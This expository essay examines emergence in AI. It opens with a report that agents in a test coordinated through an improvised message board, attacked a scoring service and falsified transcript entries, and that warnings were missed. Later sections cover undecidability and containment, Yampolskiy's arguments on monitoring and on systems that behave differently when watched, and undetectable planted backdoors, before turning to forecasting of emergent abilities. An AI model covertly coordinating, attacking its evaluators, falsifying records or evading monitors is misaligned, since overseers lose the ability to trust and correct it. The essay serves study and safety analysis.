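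The record had other weaknesses. The transcripts didn't give the times of individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much text for people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents. It warns that their analysis contained mistakes and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. METR still doesn't know why a large share of the agents in the group stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

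METR also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The logs record one run in detail. They can show which message led to which action, but without further runs they can't show how often the same setup would lead to an attack, or whether the attack would have happened without the agent that made the first discovery.

### Which kind of emergence this was

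OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an earlier message board as "emergent". In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other, and an internal team noticed some of this around the end of the month. In late June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI shut down the compromised service in early July, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet grasp how significant the communication was. After the tests resumed, the agents started a new board with a more structured way of communicating. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack was over.

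OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The incident fits weak emergence in Chalmers's sense. Nobody designed the division of labour, and it surprised the people in charge, but METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In their written reasoning, the agents also gave ordinary motives for joining the attack, such as learning how the scorer worked and helping other agents. Nothing in the record suggests that a model did anything except compute its next token from its input. But nobody recomputed the individual steps to check, so the logs don't rule out a configurational law.

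The evidence for Bedau's kind of emergence is more mixed. Quite possibly nobody could have derived the exact sequence of 70,000 messages without running the whole group. But there was a rough shortcut for predicting the most important fact, that the agents would find a way to communicate. Agents had already done so in May, and according to OpenAI, the July agents that ran on its internal research model had been in training while that earlier board existed.

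## Questions about behaviour that no general procedure can answer

The proof that Langton's ant always leaves any limited area covers every starting board, but somebody had to think of it. Developers would rather have a program that could read any other program's code and prove whether it could ever do something forbidden. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can do this for every program, even when the question is as simple as whether a program ever stops.

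### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which is which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that there is no such number.

Turing's result, the undecidability of the halting problem, says that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. The idea of the proof is to build a program that does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts:

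1. Suppose someone has written a checker, H. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly returns "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the code of a program, it runs H to find out what that program would do with its own code as input.
3. If H returns "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own code. If H returns "stops", D loops. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

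The proof is about Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. It doesn't depend on chance or on any missing information, since H has D's complete code.

### From halting to harm

In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain input-output behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. For instance, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it squares its input. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length.

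Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to safety. They suppose that someone has a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program will harm people. They then take an arbitrary program T with an input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, without any contact with the outside world.
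2. If T finishes, it runs a routine that harms people.

The new program is harmful only if T stops. The procedure for detecting harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If T is the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, determining whether the new program is harmful would settle the conjecture.

The theorem is about all possible programs, but a developer has only one. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Such a machine could receive any program as input, so no algorithm could decide for every input whether the machine would do harm. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

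### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. It allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". A cautious checker could reject every program that contains the harmful routine, without trying to work out whether T stops. It would reject some programs that would never do harm, but it would never approve a harmful program of this kind. Many compilers similarly reject some programs that would have run without error, because they can't confirm that every operation will receive the right kind of data.

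A developer who needs one safe system can accept such wrongful rejections. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think a machine restricted in this way would be of little help with epidemics or climate change. That may be right, but it is an engineering judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem.

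They also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these are not the troublesome cases. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all those with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, but mathematicians can work on one size at a time. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best five-state machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. But the methods needed become more complex without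 limit as the machines get larger.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Turing's theorem supports only the weaker claim that no single procedure answers certain questions about such models in every case. Most of their behaviour could still be easy to predict.

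### Machines with limits

Real computers have limited memory, which removes the theoretical obstacle. A machine with $M$ bits of memory and no new input has at most $2^M$ states. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps for ever. An observer who waits $2^M$ steps will therefore know whether it stops.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) responds that checking a computer would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking by an even larger one. But the check needs only about twice the machine's memory. An observer can run two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other, and see whether they are ever in the same state after the start. The main obstacle is time, because a machine with just a million bits of memory can have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states,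 a number with 301,030 digits.

Limits also block the trick in Turing's proof. D has to run H and then do the opposite. If H needs more time or memory than D has, D can't finish running it.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems so that they always stop. An ordinary neural network already does, because it carries out a fixed number of operations on each input. A language model might produce tokens forever if it never produced the end-of-text token, so operators set a maximum length. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which needs its own limit, such as a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps.

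If the input is also limited to $L$ bits, a tester can in theory try all $2^L$ inputs and check each output. Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable", and suggest designing systems so that a check takes something like $2^{80}$ steps. At a trillion steps a second, that would take one computer about 38,000 years, though a million computers could do it in two weeks.

They go too far when they suggest that guaranteed halting is enough to make a system's other properties decidable. A program could read a number $n$, run T for $n$ steps, and give a harmful answer only if T has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives a harmful answer means deciding whether T ever stops. A single limit on running time for all inputs would make the question decidable, because the program could then read only a limited amount of text.

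Melo and colleagues' other main proposal avoids having to verify the model. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works perfectly if the rule is that a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For a rule against harm, someone would first have to write a judge that recognises harm, which they accept is the main difficulty. An agent might also do damage through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

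They also suggest that a system's goal could include a penalty that grows with time, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. However, they warn that a trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its developers specified. The penalty might not stop such a model, but a counter outside the model still would.

### Why a finite network is hard to check

Trying every input is the slowest way to check a network, and researchers can often do better. But there is a good reason to doubt that any method is fast for every network. A common type of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons of this type can do logic. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, then

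$$c = 1-\max(0,\;1-x-y-z)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. Writing $1-x$ in place of $x$ turns "x" into "not x". A final neuron can then combine $m$ conditions of this kind:

$$\text{output} = \max\bigl(0,\;c_1+c_2+\dots+c_m-(m-1)\bigr).$$

The output is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Asking whether any input makes this small network output 1 is the same as asking whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions, which computer scientists call the satisfiability problem. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast method for finding answers would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. Every known method for satisfiability takes exponentially long in the worst cases. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

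A general method for verifying networks would have to handle these networks too, so in the worst cases it would be impossibly slow unless satisfiability turns out to be easy. But developers don't train networks to encode logic puzzles, and existing programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly. A particular language model might be much easier to check than the hardest network of its size, although its size alone is a serious obstacle.

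Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that full undecidability returns even for finite hardware. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. This is compatible with the argument about limited memory because his result covers all finite hardware configurations, which have no maximum size, so a search through larger and larger machines may never end. If a developer checks only one machine of known size, the search does end, though only after an absurdly long time.

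### Undecidable magnets

Some physicists see undecidability as evidence of emergence in nature. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, studied the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1, that interact only with their nearest neighbours. Its ground state is the arrangement of spins with the lowest total energy.

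The interactions between spins can be chosen so that the ground state records a computation. An external magnetic field fixes the input along one edge of the grid. Each further band of spins has the lowest energy only if it correctly encodes the next step of a cellular automaton. Some one-dimensional automata can carry out any computation, so an infinite grid can record the entire history of any program.

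Gu and colleagues make the result visible at large scale by adding blocks of spins that are all 0 or all 1, depending on a single bit of the computation. If the blocks are large enough, they dominate the magnetisation, which is the proportion of spins with the value 1. The magnetisation therefore depends on what the computation does in the long run, so no algorithm can calculate it for every lattice of this kind. For any fixed set of axioms, there is also a particular lattice whose magnetisation nobody can derive from them.

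Every spin obeys the same local rule, and together the spins fix the magnetisation, so no new law is at work. Whether the magnetisation is strongly emergent depends on what "deducible" means. If it means that a finite proof exists, the magnetisation of some lattices is strongly emergent. But Chalmers's superbeing, with unlimited time and memory, could follow the computation through infinitely many steps and work out the average, so the magnetisation is not strongly emergent on his definition.

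The result depends on the lattice being infinite. A lattice of 10 by 10 spins has $2^{100}$ possible arrangements, or about $10^{30}$, and a computer could in principle calculate the energy of each and pick the lowest. Gu and colleagues accept that finite systems are generally computable, but point out that physicists rely on infinite models to understand real materials. For example, *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that a perfectly sharp phase transition can occur only in an infinite system, while a finite magnet shows a very steep change.

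An infinite model of a magnet is useful because a large finite magnet behaves almost the same way, but a large finite version of an undecidable system can behave differently from the infinite one. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) studied whether chains of quantum particles have a gap between the lowest energy and the next one up. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) had addressed the same question for two-dimensional lattices that grow without limit. Bausch and colleagues found that some chains have a constant gap at every length up to an uncomputably large one, and then lose it. A physicist with a real chain of this kind would measure a gap, and the answer for the infinite chain would not matter to her.

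Undecidability can also disappear after a tiny change to the system, as Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed for the same family of chains in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026). In the original design, markers divide the chain into segments, and each segment lowers the energy by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer. The new version adds a small energy penalty $\varepsilon$ for every marker. For long segments, the penalty outweighs the reduction, so it is enough to check chains up to a certain length. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the question becomes decidable. This result covers only one family of chains, but it is a reason not to expect undecidability in systems that nobody has carefully designed to have it.

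Properties of finite lattices can still be hard to compute in practice. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete properties of finite ones. Similarly, limiting the size of a neural network replaces an impossible calculation with one that may take far too long.

### Forecasts that reach the system

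Melo and colleagues illustrate Turing's proof with a librarian whose catalogue says whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own entry and does the opposite. The same thing can happen to any forecast that reaches the system it is about:

1. A forecaster announces whether a system will press a button in the next minute.
2. The system reads the announcement before it acts.
3. Its program presses the button only if the announcement was that it would not.
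4. Whichever announcement the forecaster makes is therefore false.

Even Chalmers's superbeing couldn't announce a true prediction of what the program will do, although the program is only a few lines of code. The forecaster can still know exactly what the system will do after each announcement. She could announce "it will press" while privately recording that it won't.

Keeping the forecast secret therefore solves the problem, as long as the system can't work out the forecast for itself. In the halting proof, D calculates the prediction by running H, without being told it. Secrecy is enough when the system lacks the forecaster's method, the computing power to use that method, or some necessary information, such as the random seed.

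A developer who runs a copy of a model in private is in a good position to predict its behaviour, because the copy never receives the result of its own run. A model with a fixed running time also cannot simulate its entire run and then reverse the outcome, because the simulation would use up all its time. A published forecast is less secure, because an agent could find it by searching the web or it could end up in a later model's training data.

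Many forecasts stay true after everyone has heard them. For example, if a timer outside a system's control will cut its power within an hour, the system can't avoid stopping by then, even if it has been given that forecast.

### Predicting a stronger player

A forecaster may also fail because the system is better at the task than she is. If a club player could foresee every move that a champion chess program would make against her, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program. She isn't, so she can't foresee them all, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. This limit is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program gets stronger, a weaker player is less likely to guess its moves but can be more confident of the result.

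The principle is about what someone can work out unaided. The club player could find each move in advance by running an exact copy of the program, but she would be relying on the copy's skill rather than her own. She could predict some moves by herself, such as when the rules allow only one.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the principle into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. He says this rules out only precise and consistent prediction of every action, and that people could still make statistical forecasts that beat chance.

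Yampolskiy then concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but this doesn't follow. A safety guarantee only needs to exclude certain actions, as a chess program's code excludes illegal moves. A guarantee that rests on a physical limit or a simple external check could hold however clever the system was. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

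The result may be harder to foresee with an AI system than with a chess program. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew it would try to win because they had built it to. The developers of a trained model may not know what goal, if any, it has learned, so they could be confident that it would succeed at something without knowing what.

In a later paper, *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2023) argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict all its capabilities before they appear. Many of his reasons are practical, such as slow human reactions and the possibility of trillions of agents. Others concern deception, including systems that behave differently when they recognise that someone is watching. He also says that emergent properties are undetectable in advance "by definition", but that is true only of some definitions. The glider,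 for example, is emergent in the ordinary sense, and anyone can predict it from the rules.

Yampolskiy also lists measures worth trying. One is to log everything a system does from its first run. A system can't hide its reasoning before it has decided to do so, so the log should show that decision, provided people can read it. Another is to give two copies of the system the same task in slightly different words and shut both down if their plans differ radically. Neither measure would be worth trying if monitoring were useless, so his case is better read as an argument that monitoring can't be perfect.

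His best evidence comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can then change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In one version, someone without the key has no efficient way to find an input on which the model and one without the backdoor give different answers. In a stronger version, even someone with the complete code can't tell the two models apart in a feasible amount of time.

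This result applies to a single finite model, so limits on memory and running time don't remove the problem. But it assumes that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that training produces such backdoors by accident. In some cases, the attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training. A client could block that route by choosing the random numbers herself and checking that the trainer used them.

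## Whether new abilities can be forecast before a model is trained

Forecasters cannot inspect a model that has not been trained yet, so they have to predict its abilities mainly from the results of smaller models. Much of the debate about "emergence" in AI since 2022 has been about how well they can do this.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers can forecast fairly easily how well a model will predict text, which they measure by its loss. For a single token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and computation.

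Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrast this curve with sudden changes in particular abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than six billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare the difference to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task is a tiny part of what the loss measures, so a model's score on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves.

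Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, built without the major design changes they had suggested, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

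Emergence in this sense is about scale, and it doesn't imply strong emergence, which is about how a whole relates to its parts. A small model is not a part of a larger one, so an ability can surprise people who have studied only small models and still follow from the large model's weights and code. A strongly emergent ability could also conceivably improve so steadily with size that people could predict it by extrapolation.

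### How a metric can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A common metric, exact match, gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer of $L$ tokens is right with probability $p^L$. For ten tokens:

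| **Chance that each token is right** | **Chance that all ten are right** | **Average number of wrong tokens** |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, the model's mistakes fall from five to two, but its score rises by only 11 percentage points. Eliminating another 1.5 mistakes between the last two rows raises the score by 49 points.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.1 per cent of questions correctly has a 90 per cent chance of getting none right in a test of 100, so a graph would probably show its score as zero.

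Schaeffer and colleagues then combined this arithmetic with a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token is $(c/N)^a$ for a model with $N$ parameters, where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. The chance of a correct token is then $\exp(-(c/N)^a)$, and the exact-match score is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\bigl(-L\,(c/N)^a\bigr).$$

The addition scores that Ganguli and colleagues reported fit this formula well. Their results at 13 and 175 billion parameters determine the curve, with $a$ at about 0.93. At six billion parameters, the curve gives a score of about 0.6 per cent, which agrees with their report that smaller models scored below 1 per cent. The curve was fitted after the fact and has only this one loose check, but it shows how a smooth trend could produce such a jump.

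Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact match.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, and just two accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed cases. One was exact match, and the other gives a model a point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, however narrow the lead. The 92 per cent figure would be stronger evidence if we knew how many tasks used each metric, since a widely used metric will appear in more of the claims. But they also deliberately produced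 jumps in image-processing networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues state that their results don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments compare models of different sizes, so they provide little evidence about how any one model relates to its parts.

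### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

CSET points out that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in practice, because a model that can almost do a task is little more useful than one that can't do it. A program that breaks into a computer may fail because of one wrong character. A forecaster could still use a smooth metric to predict when the whole program will work, and CSET accepts that this worked for addition. But researchers devised the smooth metrics after they saw the jumps. For a task such as planning a biological attack, it isn't obvious what partial success would be or how to measure it.

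Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were close to chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

A smooth metric may also measure something other than the ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the Brier score, one of the metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter averages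 0.75. The second score is half as high, and so better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues used other metrics and still found that some abilities appeared only once a model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also changed the metric in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Performance on both tests still began to rise suddenly at a certain point.

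A jump in ability can also come from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric won't enable a network with too few layers to solve it. But a forecaster who knew how many layers each level of difficulty required could say in advance which networks would fail, so even a real jump can be predictable.

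### Luck in training

Most graphs of abilities against model size show only one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared many runs at each size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

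Successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks reached a minimum size, such as three layers, and their share then grew gradually as the networks got larger. The jump in a typical run came at a larger size, when success became more common than failure. Successful and failed runs still formed two visible groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the loss, so the metric was not the only cause.

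The same smooth change in probability can produce different patterns of results when a developer trains only one model at each size. Suppose the chance that a training run produces an ability is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four increasing sizes. The developer has a 34 per cent chance of seeing a single jump at the third size, 23 per cent at the fourth and 15 per cent at the second. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the ability appears at the second size, disappears at the third and returns at the fourth.

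Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent questions, most runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some still did, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent questions, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10 per cent questions.

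Much of the difference between the groups was in whether a training run had learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about harder abilities such as reasoning. Still, it gives forecasters a reason to predict the probability that an ability will appear at a given model size, instead of a single size at which it will appear. A run's seed, data and code determine which group it falls into, so the variation is not fundamentally random.

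### How often the trend holds

If a larger model's loss is predictable, a forecaster can try to work out its score from the loss. In the simplest cases, the relation is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is a measure of the loss on some chosen text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, went up and down, were too noisy to read, showed no trend or suddenly took off.

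The text used to measure a model's loss can also change the forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on text from C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

Whether scores follow a predictable trend can depend on the details of the test and the range of models studied. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on another test, BoolQ, showed no trend in one of these studies because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

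The figure of 39 per cent comes from one set of models and one formula, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. A task that doesn't fit this formula might fit another. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may help.

Part of the difficulty of forecasting abilities may come from comparing models with different training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models with the same loss and the same training data have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. A developer who keeps the data fixed may therefore be able to forecast quite well, but developers often want to change the data in the hope of giving the next model new abilities.

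### Moving the jump to a smaller model

Extrapolation is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on examples of a particular task, can produce a trend. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples allows even weaker models to succeed.

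To forecast the jump for ordinary prompting, they worked as follows:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, all with scores near chance.
2. Fine-tune these copies on different numbers of examples, $D$.
3. Find the loss $E$ at which the score starts to rise for each $D$, by fitting $\text{score} = A\max(E-\text{loss},0)+B$.
4. Model how this point moves, using $E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$.
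5. Extend that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the two formulas together to predict how low a model's loss must be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curves to OpenLLaMA models with three billion parameters and checked them against models with seven and 13 billion. The predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) on all four tests. To find how early they could have predicted correctly, they repeated the fit without the copies of the small model saved later in training. The earliest model that could do MMLU had used 4.3 times as much training computation as the largest model they needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

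All the larger models already existed, so these were tests in hindsight. A fourfold lead is also smaller than some increases in computation from one model to the next. The PaLM model that passed the word-meaning test used eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so the method, applied to GPT-3 with the same lead, might not have predicted that result.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Models of 70 and 325 billion parameters would differ in loss by only about 0.15 nats, so a prediction that was off by 0.1 nats would meet the researchers' standard for success but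 could be wrong about the model's size by a factor of two or more.

Forecasts can reach much further for abilities that smaller models already have to some degree. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 report, had demonstrated such predictions across a thousandfold difference in computation. OpenAI was forecasting the abilities of its own new model, but this doesn't solve the problem of forecasting an ability that no earlier model shows.

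### Learning from other developers' models

Forecasters outside AI laboratories may not have a series of small models trained in the same way. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, use the published results of many model families instead. Models that do well on one test often do well on others, so forecasters can use these correlations to estimate how a new model will perform.

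Developers differ in more than how much computation they use. After the main training, they teach their models to follow instructions or improve them in other ways, which can change scores a great deal with little extra computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a ceiling near the top of the range of scores that models reach after this further training, and examines whether that ceiling changes over time. For safety, a ceiling can be more useful than an average, because people usually worry most about the most capable model. But if developers invent a better method of further training, a ceiling estimated from past results may be too low.

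A model's abilities remain hard to forecast even after training. CSET notes that people later discovered that asking a model to "think step by step" could greatly improve its mathematics without changing any weights. Forecasting what a model can do therefore partly involves forecasting how people will learn to use it.

### Warnings during training

Once a training run has started, researchers can look inside the network for early signs of a new ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Feynman" followed "Richard" once, a model with this ability will predict "Feynman" the next time "Richard" appears. Researchers already knew that an attention mechanism focused on the previous token usually forms before induction, because it helps the network record which token came before each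 one.

Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The earlier mechanism typically crossed a fixed threshold about 975 steps before that, a warning of roughly 15 per cent of the training run. A drop in the training loss predicted equally well which runs would acquire the ability first, but it came only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

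Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten with a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, because the warning usually came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. This rule held in all five runs of a further blind test.

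The warning could also be false. Howe designed a language in which looking back one token was useful for other reasons, then prevented induction from forming, and the warning still appeared in all ten runs. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the internal mechanism removed the false warnings.

This is a single-author preprint, and its forecasts covered only tiny models and one ability whose mechanism was already known. The test was still more demanding than fitting a curve to past results, because Howe had to commit to a rule before seeing the new runs. The method can't help a developer decide whether to start training, but it could help with deciding whether to continue if researchers knew which mechanism to watch for.

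Advanced language models don't yet seem to remove this need for knowledge. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether they could forecast single runs from the scores so far. Across eight sources of data, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 reliably beat a forecast that the last score would stay the same. Both beat it on two sources and did worse on two others. When scores had levelled off, both models tended to predict gains that never came. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an improvement of more than 1 per cent in 81 per cent of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for LC-PFN, a program for extrapolating learning curves.

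### What a failed forecast shows

Forecasts by people have a mixed record too. CSET describes competitions run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which researchers predicted how well language models would do on certain tests. Their 2021 predictions for the following year were far too low, but their 2022 predictions for 2023 were much more accurate. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the 2021 predictions were wrong at least partly because of poor judgement or missing information, which forecasters could correct.

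Many surprises involve abilities that nobody thought to test for. Ganguli and colleagues argue that because a model can respond to almost any text, even its developers may not know about an ability until someone tries the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to talk about any subject. The game's makers could not have predicted this from a scaling curve for addition. This kind of surprise can happen simply because the forecaster left an ability off the list.

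A failed forecast is weak evidence for strong emergence. Before training, a forecaster has to predict the result without running the whole process, and most of what would determine that result is missing or would take too much computation to work out. The test may have been too coarse, the seed unlucky or the training data different. The theory may also have been wrong, as it was when GPT-3's developers blamed the model's design for a failure that more scale could fix. A forecast can fail in any of these ways even if the code, the data and the seed determine every step of training.

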